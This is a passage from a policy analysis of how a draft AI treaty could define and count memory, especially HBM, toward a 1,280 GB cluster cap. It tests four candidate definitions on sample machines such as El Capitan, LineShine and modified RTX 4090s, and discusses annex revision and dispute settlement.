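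All six machines have more memory relative to their arithmetic speed than an H100 does, so a memory cap would restrict scientific computing more than an arithmetic cap would. The difference is largest for Fugaku. A 1,280 GB cap would allow an owner 40 of its processors, while the draft treaty's computing limit would allow about 1,170.

### Which of them could train large models

El Capitan could train very large models. At a third of its theoretical speed, it would take about 46 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Memory would hardly constrain it, since its 5.9 PB can hold the training state of 369 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. Frontier, Aurora and CNIS also have hardware suited to training such models. JUPITER Booster and Switzerland's Alps use Nvidia's GH200, the superchip used in the offloading experiments.

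Fugaku could train a large model, but inefficiently. It needs almost nine times as much power as El Capitan to do the same amount of arithmetic, so anyone who wanted to train a frontier model would do better to use the electricity to run accelerators.

LineShine is harder to classify. It has no GPUs, but its CPUs contain units for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Zhou and colleagues used LineShine and CNIS to train models that predict the forces between atoms. They fully trained only a version with 1.1 billion parameters, but in shorter runs a version with 11.5 billion reached 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on LineShine. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take less than ten days. The standard software made poor use of the HBM, and the team had to rewrite several parts to cut the time per training step from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. These models need 32-bit numbers, but a language model could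 use LineShine's faster 16-bit arithmetic.

Much less is known about China's other large machines. The Next Platform reports that two from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, appear to use ordinary DDR4, so a cap that counted only HBM would count none of their memory. It adds that, as far as analysts at Hyperion Research know, China installed another exascale machine (one that performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second) in each of the next three years. It is unclear whether any of those use HBM. CNIS should be fast enough for the top ten of the TOP500 but is not listed there, so inspectors could not rely on the public ranking to find every large machine.

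These machines add little to a worldwide count of HBM. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that installed AI computing capacity exceeds that of 15 million H100s. At 80 GB each, those would hold about 1,200 PB. The six supercomputers in the table hold about 30 PB, or 2.5% of that. The difficulty with science under an HBM cap therefore comes from a few dozen very large and politically sensitive machines.

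### CPUs, routers and programmable chips with HBM

Intel also sold the Xeon Max, the CPU used in Aurora, for ordinary servers. Eleven servers with two of these CPUs each have a total of 1,408 GB of HBM, so a university department with a single rack could exceed the treaty's limit.

Some large routers use HBM, usually a few gigabytes per chip, to hold data packets waiting for a busy link. FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can rewire after buying them, come with up to 32 GB of HBM. Engineers use them for signal processing, fast trading and some AI. Exceeding 1,280 GB would take more than 40 of the largest FPGAs in one place.

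A treaty could safely exempt router chips, which only forward data. FPGAs should count, because their owners can configure them to run AI models.

### What ordinary DRAM would add

A typical database server, or one that runs many customers' virtual machines, has between 512 GB and 2 TB of DDR5. If host DRAM counted in full, three servers with 512 GB each would form a covered cluster. The definition would then cover servers at hospitals, banks and most companies with a server room.

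Industry estimates for the mid-2020s put server shipments at roughly 13 million a year. At 512 GB each, one year's servers would hold about 6.7 billion GB, more than five times the memory of 15 million H100s. Even if a count of all memory gave DDR5 less weight, for example 1/52, the ratio of PCIe Gen5's speed to that of an H100's HBM, a year's servers would still add about a tenth of the existing AI total. A good year for server sales could therefore hide a substantial build-up of AI hardware.

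Phones and many cars use LPDDR, and game consoles use GDDR, so counting those types everywhere would add more than a billion devices a year.

In 2024, TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up just over 10% of DRAM output by bits in 2025 and more than 30% of DRAM revenue. On those figures, extending a cap from HBM to all DRAM would cover about ten times as many gigabytes but only about three times as much in sales. HBM's share of revenue may have fallen since, because ordinary DRAM has become scarcer and more expensive. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that American trade associations, including those for carmakers and medical device makers, asked the US government in June 2026 to deal with the shortage. Licensing every module of ordinary memory would add to these companies' troubles.

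However, ordinary DRAM also matters for AI. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, and reports that OpenAI made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of world output. Much of the DRAM that an HBM-only count leaves out will presumably end up in AI servers. As with graphics memory, though, a factory count could not show which modules went to OpenAI and which to a bank.

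### Ways to narrow the count, tried on El Capitan

The supercomputer El Capitan shows how hard it is to keep machines unrelated to AI out of the count. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*, it runs in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility and is a primary platform for the Advanced Simulation and Computing program. The United States uses that program to assess its nuclear weapons without test explosions, and would not readily let Chinese inspectors see what El Capitan is running. Yet the same hardware could train a frontier model in days.

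A cluster-size threshold keeps single workstations, small FPGA installations and most routers out of an HBM count. It works badly for DDR5 because many ordinary server rooms hold more than 1,280 GB. The count would still include El Capitan, and a threshold high enough to leave out that machine would also leave out a data centre with 73,000 H100s.

**A requirement that the memory serve an accelerator** is attractive because it excludes nearly all ordinary servers. El Capitan would still count, because each of its processors contains a GPU. LineShine would not count if "accelerator" means a GPU or a similar separate chip. *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, from the machine's designers at Sun Yat-sen University, presents the lack of GPUs as its main innovation, since its CPUs run AI tasks themselves. The requirement would also exempt the 1.4 PB of HBM on Aurora's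 CPUs. A government could keep its next weapons computer out of the count by building it from CPUs with HBM.

Drafters could address this by calling any processor with matrix units an accelerator, but that would soon bring ordinary servers back in. Intel and AMD have agreed on a standard set of AI operations for their CPUs, called ACE, which TechSpot says is meant for smaller models and quick responses, not large-scale training. A better test would be memory speed, whatever kind of processor the memory serves. Each LineShine CPU reads its HBM at about 4 TB/s, faster than an H100. The clause suggested earlier for low-power and stacked memory should therefore refer to a *processor's* total bandwidth to its DRAM, not an *accelerator's*. Drafters would then need to choose the clause's speed threshold carefully, because Nvidia's Vera CPU already reaches 1.2 TB/s with low-power memory.

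**A test of the chip's main function** might compare its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations use, with its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which AI uses. The 16-bit speed is about six times the 64-bit speed on El Capitan, four times on LineShine's CPUs, and fourteen times on CNIS's accelerators. If chips with a ratio below ten were exempt as scientific, the exemption would cover El Capitan and LineShine but not CNIS, even though Zhou and colleagues trained the same AI models on LineShine and CNIS. A manufacturer could also lower an AI chip's ratio by adding 64-bit circuits.

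A deeper problem with the test is that scientific computing and AI are increasingly combined, and a chip that does both in the same afternoon has no main function for an official to identify. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) describes numerical modelling and generative AI as peers in scientific computing. Dongarra reports that one LineShine project searched 10 trillion possible drug compounds by combining AI with physical simulations.

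**Declared scientific use with inspection** is based on what the machine does rather than what it contains. An open laboratory could agree to this, give inspectors its job records, and let them rerun a sample of the work. At El Capitan, inspectors would have to judge the machine's use without seeing its programs or data.

Scher and colleagues anticipate the difficulty. Their draft allows automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, and lets inspectors restrict how chips operate, including the precision of their arithmetic. If El Capitan could use only 64-bit numbers, its nuclear simulations could mostly continue. But running at a third of its theoretical speed, it would still reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days instead of two. The draft also suggests slowing the links between chips to separate inference from training. That would not work here either, because large simulations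 also need fast links. *CerebroSim*, for example, describes a brain simulation on LineShine in which nodes exchange data intensively.

Even a small amount of undeclared use matters. France's public Jean Zay machine openly trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, Lucie 7B, in about three months. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts this at roughly 5% of the annual budget of the machine's 1,456 H100s. If inspectors of El Capitan could be sure only that 99% of its time went to simulation, the remaining 1% would be enough for almost 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

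**Licensed exemptions** would let named machines operate under special terms. The draft by Scher and colleagues could allow similar exceptions for training runs, covering medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the head of its technical body considers safe. If the vetoes held by the United States and China also covered hardware licences, the two countries would probably trade an exemption for El Capitan against one for LineShine.

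Such a trade could be lopsided. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together hold about 20.5 PB of HBM, nearly five times as much as LineShine and CNIS, though their advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. China might ask to build new machines to make up the difference. A government could also label an AI data centre a weapons laboratory, or keep an old licence while it replaced the chips with much faster ones. To prevent this, each licence should specify the site, the type and number of processors and the gigabytes of memory, and should lapse when any of these changes.

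Memory in a licensed machine can still be counted. The laboratory already publishes El Capitan's processor type, node count and memory, and the owner cannot add HBM to a finished package. Inspectors could examine Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same nodes outside the secure facility, and then would only have to count El Capitan's 90 cabinets. Counting all of El Capitan's memory toward the American total would reveal almost nothing about nuclear weapons. In exchange for the secrecy, the United States would give up a gigabyte in commercial data centres for every gigabyte in the secure facility.

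China would have to disclose more to do the same. Dongarra notes that the makers of LineShine have not said who manufactures its processor or what process the manufacturer uses. Zhou and colleagues report eight HBM stacks per processor, so each stack supplies about 500 GB/s and would need an area of 250 mm² to fall to the US density threshold. Inspectors could check that by opening one processor, but they could compare the number of stacks with a factory's records only if China named the factory.

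### Whether to cover every supercomputer

The draft treaty makes few of these distinctions. It lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered chip clusters, so El Capitan, Fugaku and Jean Zay would all have to be in declared facilities.

There is a good case for covering supercomputers. They can differ little from AI data centres: Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the TOP500, is a cloud system with H100s. An exemption would give every government an obvious place to hide a training run. Coverage does not stop scientific work, because the draft by Scher and colleagues permits monitored sites to do work unrelated to AI and encourages AI research for specific purposes such as climate modelling and materials science. Large supercomputers are also easy to find, and their operators usually advertise them.

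The case against begins with the word "supercomputer", which the draft does not define. The example also does not quite fit the limits it is meant to illustrate. The slowest machine on the November list performs 2.857 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, according to 翁. A CPU-only machine with that speed would have a TPP of about 183,000, below the limit of 253,184, although its theoretical speed might be somewhat higher. If it had no HBM, the definition would cover it only if ordinary server memory counted. A government that wanted to count host DRAM could use the example to argue that the drafters had intended to include it.

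A second objection is that the draft requires the owner of a covered machine to switch it off when inspectors cannot tell how it is being used. Applied literally to El Capitan, this rule would let a dispute over access shut down a main tool for maintaining the American nuclear arsenal. The United States would be unlikely to sign such a clause, and China might have similar worries about its own machines. Scher and colleagues hope that lighter checks at sensitive sites would make their agreement more acceptable, but they recognise that other parties might consider the difference unfair.

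On balance, supercomputers should stay covered, because the hardware is too capable to leave out. But the draft should drop "every supercomputer" from its examples and use the numerical limits to determine which ones are covered. It should also separate counting from monitoring, since parties could accept a full count of the memory in a weapons laboratory even if they could not agree on how to check its use. Counting without monitoring would leave a real gap, because El Capitan could complete a banned training run while a dispute over access was still in its early stages. Limiting the number of such sites, and the memory in each, would at least stop the gap from growing.

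## Writing the definition and testing it on sample machines

An owner must be able to tell from a memory clause which gigabytes count toward the limit. Each of the four candidate definitions fits in two or three sentences of treaty language. The versions below all use the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB, so they differ only in the memory they count.

### Four drafts

The HBM-only count can adapt the US density test by measuring the area of the memory itself and removing the exemption for memory inside a finished processor package.

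> Memory counts if it is DRAM with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre it occupies, whatever its name and whether it is loose or inside a processor package.

This is the easiest definition to enforce, because inspectors can count stacks at a few factories. Scher and colleagues already propose monitoring HBM production, along with the fabrication, testing and packaging of AI chips, so the records would exist anyway. This definition also counts loose stacks in a warehouse. The other three definitions count only memory connected to a processor, so a treaty that used one of them would need an extra sentence to cover stockpiles.

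Drafters can adapt the accelerator-memory count from the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 export rule, which included DRAM both inside and outside the chip's package.

> Memory counts if it is DRAM connected directly to an accelerator, inside or outside the accelerator's package. The total includes memory added since manufacture, memory the owner has switched off, and memory on broken accelerators until inspectors certify their destruction.

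Under this wording, a buyer gains nothing by replacing HBM with graphics memory or low-power memory, because every gigabyte still counts. The words about broken hardware follow Scher and colleagues, who treat a defective AI chip as working until its certified destruction and prohibit unauthorised salvage of its parts.

Their draft also requires governments to register covered clusters and update the register at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' type, number, serial numbers and links, but not their memory. It would show 47 modified graphics cards as 47 ordinary ones, so it should also record installed memory.

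The bandwidth test names no type of memory and no type of processor.

> Memory counts if any one processor can read it faster than 1,000 GB/s. Inspectors test all memory connected directly to the same processor as a group, and test memory reached over a link at the speed of that link. A cluster's on-chip memory need not count if it totals less than 10 GB.

The definition's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the memory technology. It covers DRAM bonded to a processor, HBM on a CPU and designs that nobody has announced yet, whatever they are called. Its second sentence stops a designer from splitting one fast memory into several slow ones on paper, and its third excludes ordinary processor caches.

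The all-memory count replaces the yes-or-no test with a weight.

> The cap counts all DRAM and on-chip memory that a processor in the cluster can read, multiplied by a weight. The weight is the fastest rate at which one processor can read the memory, divided by a reference speed, up to a maximum of 1.

The weighting leaves the least memory outside the cap, and it has no threshold that designers can exploit by staying just below it. The bandwidth test ignores a card with 999 GB/s and counts a card with 1,001 GB/s in full, while the weighting counts the two almost equally.

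### The same seven machines under each draft

The table lists the machines. "Main memory" here means the memory that does most of the AI work, or would do it.

| Machine | Main memory (GB) | Read speed per processor (GB/s) | Other memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H100 server | 8 × 80 = 640, HBM | 3,350 | 2,048, DDR5 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 × 186 = 13,392, HBM | 8,000 | 36 × 480 = 17,280, LPDDR5X |
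| 47 modified RTX 4090s | 47 × 48 = 2,256, GDDR | 1,008 | 6 × 256 = 1,536, DDR5 |
| Qualcomm AI200 rack | 56 × 768 = 43,008, LPDDR5X | 7,393 | Not included |
| Cerebras CS-4 | 3 × 44 = 132, SRAM | 43,200,000 | 6,144, DDR5 |
| Large database server | 32 × 256 = 8,192, DDR5 | 408 | None |
| El Capitan | 46,080 × 128 = 5,898,240, HBM | 5,300 | None |

The GB200 NVL72 is an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, and its figures come from Nvidia. We assume the modified cards sit in six servers with 256 GB of DDR5 each. We also assume that each server CPU has eight memory channels of 51 GB/s, or 408 GB/s in total, and that each Grace CPU reads its own memory at 512 GB/s.

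The draft treaty sets its threshold at sixteen H100s. The cap should therefore cover a machine that can train or serve large models about as well as sixteen H100s, and exclude one that clearly cannot. By that standard, it should exclude the H100 server and the database server and cover the other five machines. The modified cards are the closest to the threshold. They have 98% of the arithmetic speed of sixteen H100s and 88% of the bandwidth, but 76% more memory.

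The next table gives the gigabytes that each draft counts. A draft covers a machine if the figure exceeds 1,280 GB. The all-memory column uses the H100's 3,350 GB/s as its reference speed.

| Machine | Should it be covered? | HBM-only | Accelerator-memory | Bandwidth test | All-memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | No | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 + 249 = 889 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Yes | 13,392 | 13,392 | 13,392 | 13,392 + 2,641 = 16,033 |
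| 47 modified cards | Yes | 0, wrongly missed | 2,256 | 2,256 | 679 + 187 = 866, wrongly missed |
| AI200 rack | Yes | 0, wrongly missed | 43,008 | 43,008 | 43,008 |
| CS-4 | Yes | 0, wrongly missed | 0, wrongly missed | 132, wrongly missed | 132 + 748 = 880, wrongly missed |
| Database server | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 998 |
| El Capitan | Yes | 5,898,240 | 5,898,240 | 5,898,240 | 5,898,240 |

Counting only HBM wrongly omits three of the sample machines. The most serious omission is the AI200 rack, which has as much memory as 537 H100s but counts as zero.

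None of the four drafts covers the CS-4, because its 132 GB of SRAM, though fast, is a small amount of memory. Counting each gigabyte of SRAM as one gigabyte of accelerator memory would not help. At the 30-to-1 rate suggested earlier for a treaty that caps only memory, the CS-4 would count as 3,960 GB and be covered.

The accelerator-memory count and the bandwidth test give the same answers on these seven machines, but other hardware separates them:

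- The bandwidth test counts the HBM on the CPUs of China's LineShine supercomputer. The accelerator-memory count leaves it out unless the treaty calls those CPUs accelerators.
- The accelerator-memory count covers a server with eight of Intel's largest Crescent Island cards. The bandwidth test counts none of its 3,840 GB.
- A database server built around one of Nvidia's Vera CPUs can have 2 TB of memory at 1,200 GB/s. The bandwidth test wrongly covers it, while the accelerator-memory count leaves it alone.

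Both approaches thus have a weakness, because the accelerator-memory count depends on the definition of a processor type and the bandwidth test depends on its threshold. The modified cards exceed that threshold by only 8 GB/s, so a manufacturer could bring its next card below it by running the memory 1% slower. If the threshold were 1,400 GB/s, the figure that Intel reportedly gave its customers in 2025, the test would miss both these cards and Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500.

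### How the weighting formula behaves

The weight in the all-memory draft can be written as:

counted memory = capacity × min(1, bandwidth ÷ reference speed)

The formula is an illustration for this comparison, and no treaty or regulation uses it. In the H100 server, the HBM gets a weight of 1 and counts as 640 GB. The CPU reads the 2,048 GB of DDR5 at 408 GB/s, so the DDR5 gets a weight of 408 ÷ 3,350, or about 0.12, and counts as 249 GB.

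The result depends heavily on the reference speed. The table also shows results for a lower reference of 1,000 GB/s and a higher one of 8,000 GB/s, the speed of a Blackwell GPU.

| Machine | Reference 1,000 GB/s | Reference 3,350 GB/s | Reference 8,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 1,476, wrongly caught | 889 | 372 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 22,239 | 16,033 | 14,498 |
| 47 modified cards | 2,883 | 866, wrongly missed | 363, wrongly missed |
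| AI200 rack | 43,008 | 43,008 | 39,745 |
| CS-4 | 2,639 | 880, wrongly missed | 445, wrongly missed |
| Database server | 3,342, wrongly caught | 998 | 418 |
| El Capitan | 5,898,240 | 5,898,240 | 3,907,584 |

The large machines are covered at any of these speeds. The low reference speed also covers the graphics cards, but it includes two servers that should be excluded. It covers the CS-4 only because of the DDR5 in the server beside it, which the owner could move to another building.

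The high reference speed loosens the whole cap, even though the limit in gigabytes stays the same. Sixteen H100s would count as 536 GB instead of 1,280, so an owner could keep 38 of them. Anyone who proposes a new reference speed should therefore have to propose a matching change to the limit.

No reference speed sorts both the graphics cards and the database server correctly. The cards exceed the 1,280 GB limit only if the reference is below about 2,270 GB/s, and the database server stays under it only if the reference is above about 2,610 GB/s. The formula treats a large amount of slow memory as equal to a small amount of fast memory, and the database server has a very large amount of slow memory.

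Squaring the weight helps, because it penalises slow memory more. With a reference of 1,200 GB/s and a squared weight, the cards count as 1,769 GB, the database server as 947 and the H100 server as 877. Only the CS-4 is still in the wrong place. But if each CPU in the database server had twelve memory channels instead of eight, the server would count as 2,131 GB and be covered. Server CPUs are gaining bandwidth quickly, so a formula tuned to today's machines would soon begin to cover ordinary ones.

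Weighting also makes inspection harder. An inspector has to establish only the capacity of the accelerators' DRAM for the accelerator-memory count, but needs the capacity and speed of every kind of memory in the building for the weighted count. An error in any of those figures changes the total. The formula is better suited to comparing national stocks, where a rough figure is enough, than to deciding whether one owner has broken the law.

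### Combining memory with arithmetic speed

A treaty can combine a memory limit and an arithmetic limit in two ways. An "either limit" rule covers any cluster that exceeds at least one of them, while a "both limits" rule covers only clusters that exceed both. Scher and colleagues use the "either limit" rule, with an arithmetic limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

The table applies both rules to the seven machines, using the accelerator-memory count for memory. El Capitan's arithmetic speed is based on AMD's peak figure of about 981 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second for each processor.

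| Machine | Arithmetic speed (H100-equivalents) | Over the memory limit? | Either limit | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | No | Outside | Outside |
| GB200 NVL72 | 182 | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| 47 modified cards | 15.7 | Yes | Covered | Outside, wrongly missed |
| AI200 rack | Unpublished | Yes | Covered | Probably covered |
| CS-4 | 76 to 95 | No | Covered | Outside, wrongly missed |
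| Database server | Under 1 | No | Outside | Outside |
| El Capitan | 45,700 | Yes | Covered | Covered |

The "either" rule classifies all seven machines correctly. It covers the CS-4 because of its arithmetic speed, whereas no memory definition could cover that machine at the 1,280 GB limit without a special rate for SRAM. The modified cards are just under the arithmetic limit, but the rule covers them because of their memory. Replacing the accelerator-memory count with the bandwidth test gives the same result.

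An HBM-only count also covers more machines under the "either" rule. The arithmetic limit covers the CS-4 and probably the AI200 rack, since 56 cards would exceed 16 H100-equivalents if each had more than about 29% of an H100's speed, and even an RTX 4090 has 33%. The 47 modified cards would still not be covered. In practice, the HBM-only count would then differ from broader counts only on hardware with a lot of memory and little arithmetic speed, which is also what someone evading the cap would want to build.

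The word "or" matters in the definition because a cluster can exceed one limit without exceeding the other. Scher and colleagues' list of covered clusters includes a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips, a Google accelerator. At Google's published figures of 32 GB and 918 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip, the pod has 1,024 GB of memory and the arithmetic speed of 29.7 H100s. It exceeds the arithmetic limit but not the memory limit, so a rule that required both would leave it out. Such a rule would also let an owner keep 29 WSE-3 Turbo wafers, with the arithmetic speed of about 730 H100s, outside monitoring even if SRAM counted, because their 1,276 GB is below the memory limit.

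A "both" rule is attractive because it excludes machines that a memory count catches by mistake. If all memory counted in full, the database server would have 8,192 GB and be covered under an "either" rule, which can only add machines to those the memory count catches. A "both" rule would exclude the server because its processors do so little AI arithmetic.

A small floor on arithmetic speed achieves much of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. A treaty could keep the "either" rule but ignore the memory of any server with less than one H100-equivalent of arithmetic speed, unless that memory is HBM. With this floor and a reference speed of 2,000 GB/s, the weighted all-memory count also sorts all seven machines correctly. The exception for HBM is necessary because smugglers have already shipped HBM in packages with very slow processors. The floor should apply to each server separately, because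 the combined arithmetic speed of a room full of database servers would exceed it.

US export rules contain versions of both approaches. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a chip to be below both an arithmetic limit and a bandwidth limit to qualify for case-by-case review. This is equivalent to the "either" rule, since exceeding either limit disqualifies the chip. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post from a data-centre services company, gives it a TPP of 20,800 against the limit of 21,000. The draft treaty's arithmetic limit would allow an owner twelve MI325Xs, but its memory limit would allow only five because each has 256 GB of HBM.

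The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier advice to chip factories worked more like a "both" rule. In 2023 it told them to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors *and* HBM. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was inadequate. Some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the export limits on performance. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

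Those faults came mainly from the number, so they are not a reason to reject every "both" rule. But they show how a designer can escape such a rule by staying below just one threshold. The bureau replaced the advice with a presumption that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. One way to rebut the presumption was to have a trusted packaging company confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Products with HBM would thus face a stricter test for arithmetic, and a treaty could copy this third way of combining memory and arithmetic.

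### What belongs in an annex

Any speed or density threshold, or list of memory types, will need changing during the life of a treaty. Scher and colleagues say the quantities in their draft are guesses and expect many details to move into annexes. They compare this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements with each country.

For memory, the treaty itself should contain the 1,280 GB limit, the size of a gigabyte, and the choice between "either" and "both", because these determine how strict the treaty is. The annex can contain the speed threshold, the method of measurement, and the list of constructions that inspectors presume to be fast. Negotiators could then update the technical test without renegotiating the treaty.

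### Two precedents for revision

The US definition of advanced DRAM shows how easily experts can choose the wrong numbers. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its 18-nanometre limit with tests for cell area and memory density. Six weeks later, it raised the cell-area threshold by 37% and lowered the density threshold by 31%.

The December figures came from an industry roadmap, which gives a theoretical model of an 18-nanometre memory chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security then examined production data and found that real chips of that generation had larger cells and lower density. Its definition had therefore missed some of the DRAM it was meant to cover, including memory used for HBM. The January revision also corrected a mix-up between gigabytes and gigabits in the note.

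Checking the December numbers against a few chips already on sale might have revealed the problem before publication. A treaty should require the same check. The technical body could keep an agreed list of real machines, like the seven above, and publish the result for each one before any change to the annex takes effect. The list should include machines that the cap should not cover, because testing only AI hardware cannot show whether the definition wrongly includes other machines.

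A treaty would be hard to correct that quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the January change as one of several technical corrections, but the change extended controls to DRAM factories that the December definition had not covered. One government can do that alone. Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could veto the same edit to protect a factory, even if the edit looked technical. Even the January rule needed a correction. On February 14, 2025, the bureau published one that concerned a different part of the regulations.

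The other precedent is a proposal for thresholds that move on a schedule. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a committee of the US Congress that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, sent a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales to China. American companies could sell chips only slightly better than the best that China could make in commercially relevant quantities. Officials would set the threshold using an annual intelligence assessment of Chinese production, and it would have four parts:

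- total processing performance
- performance density, which relates arithmetic speed to die area
- the speed of links between chips
- memory bandwidth

The letter also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's, to stop buyers from getting around the chip threshold with huge numbers of permitted chips. Memory appears only in the limits on each chip, so the proposal does not count total memory across machines.

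The Commerce Department chose fixed limits instead in its January 2026 rule. Even so, a treaty could usefully copy the proposal's fixed review date and its naming of the evidence on which to base the review. The evidence would have to change, because China would not accept a threshold set by American intelligence agencies. Factory records and laboratory tests would be easier for both sides to accept.

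The threshold would also have to move in a different direction. The committee's threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved, which makes sense for a seller trying to stay slightly ahead. If a cap's speed threshold rose with the best hardware, it would gradually release older machines that were as capable as ever. For example, if the weighting formula took its reference speed from Nvidia's Rubin, at 22,000 GB/s, sixteen H100s would count as only 195 GB. An owner could then keep 105 H100s under the same 1,280 GB limit.

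Better software also makes slow memory more useful over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But faster server CPUs will bring more ordinary machines above any fixed threshold. The arithmetic floor handles that better than a higher threshold would, because it exempts ordinary servers without exempting graphics cards and AI accelerators.

A review clause could combine these points:

> The technical body reviews the annex every year. It may lower a speed threshold after testing the change on the agreed list of machines. Raising a threshold requires the consent of every member of the Executive Council.

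Companies would worry about a threshold that is easy to lower and hard to raise, because their servers might become covered at short notice. They could have a transition period after each change to the annex, such as the 120 days that Scher and colleagues give governments to register covered clusters after the treaty takes effect.

Scheduling changes to a limit years in advance is a weaker alternative to regular review. A schedule gives industry some certainty, but nobody can know in 2026 how fast an ordinary server will be in 2029. The US transistor limits for chips without HBM were due to rise in 2027 and 2029. Morrison Foerster report that in November 2026, before the first increase, the bureau narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption that a chip is controlled.

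### New kinds of memory

The bandwidth test covers new memory automatically if it is fast enough. The definitions for the HBM-only count and the accelerator-memory count are more likely to need an addition, for example if a manufacturer attaches something other than DRAM to an accelerator. The draft treaty's emergency power covers the size of a cluster but not definitions, so an addition would have to wait until the United States and China agreed to it.

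Extending the emergency power to definitions would not be enough, because a government whose companies used the new memory could withhold its vote and let the change lapse after thirty days. A new-memory clause should reverse this default:

> If the technical body finds that a new type of memory meets the speed test in the annex, or has a construction listed there, that memory counts from the date of the finding. It stops counting only if the Executive Council decides unanimously to exclude it.

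The US presumption about advanced chips is a useful model. The bureau adopted it because factories could not check their customers' claims about performance but could check the manufacturing process and, with the packaging company's help, the number of transistors. A similar presumption for memory would rely on features that a laboratory can check on a sample, such as area, capacity and vertical connections. Memory with those features would count unless the manufacturer showed that it was too slow.

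Governments may hesitate to accept a rule that can expand without their vote. Limiting the clause to memory that meets a test already in the annex would reassure them somewhat, because the technical body could not use the clause to count all server memory. Adding memory that met none of the existing tests would still require a political decision.

### Who settles a dispute

Suppose the United States believes that HiBL, the memory on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, exceeds the density line, and China says it does not. Under the draft treaty, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. If that did not resolve the dispute, the United States could take the matter to the Executive Council, which could ask the technical body for documents, closed technical meetings and a recommendation.

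The procedure is fast until the council has to decide. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country could block a ruling against itself. A challenge inspection would not resolve the deadlock, because it also requires consensus. Such inspections are also limited to 20 a year in any one country, and using them to measure memory packages would be wasteful.

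Most disputes of this kind depend on a measurement, which a laboratory can settle. Each side could nominate one laboratory, and those two could choose a third. The three would sample chips at random from a data centre or factory, measure the area and bandwidth, and decide by majority within a fixed time. The January 2026 export rule already relies on independent laboratories.

Some disputes are about wording, which measurement can't settle, such as whether a Grace CPU's memory is "connected directly" to the GPU beside it. The annex should settle the cases that negotiators can foresee by listing products and the number of gigabytes each adds to the total. The laboratories could compare an unlisted product with the nearest listed one, and the Executive Council would have to decide only the cases on which the laboratories disagreed.

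The treaty also has to say whether disputed memory counts toward the cap while the dispute continues. If it doesn't, the owner can keep installing it and gains from every delay. But if all disputed memory counts, a rival could use false complaints to force ordinary machines into monitored facilities. Counting it provisionally is safer if the complaint must include a measurement or a photograph of the memory's construction, and if the provisional count ends when the laboratories miss their deadline.
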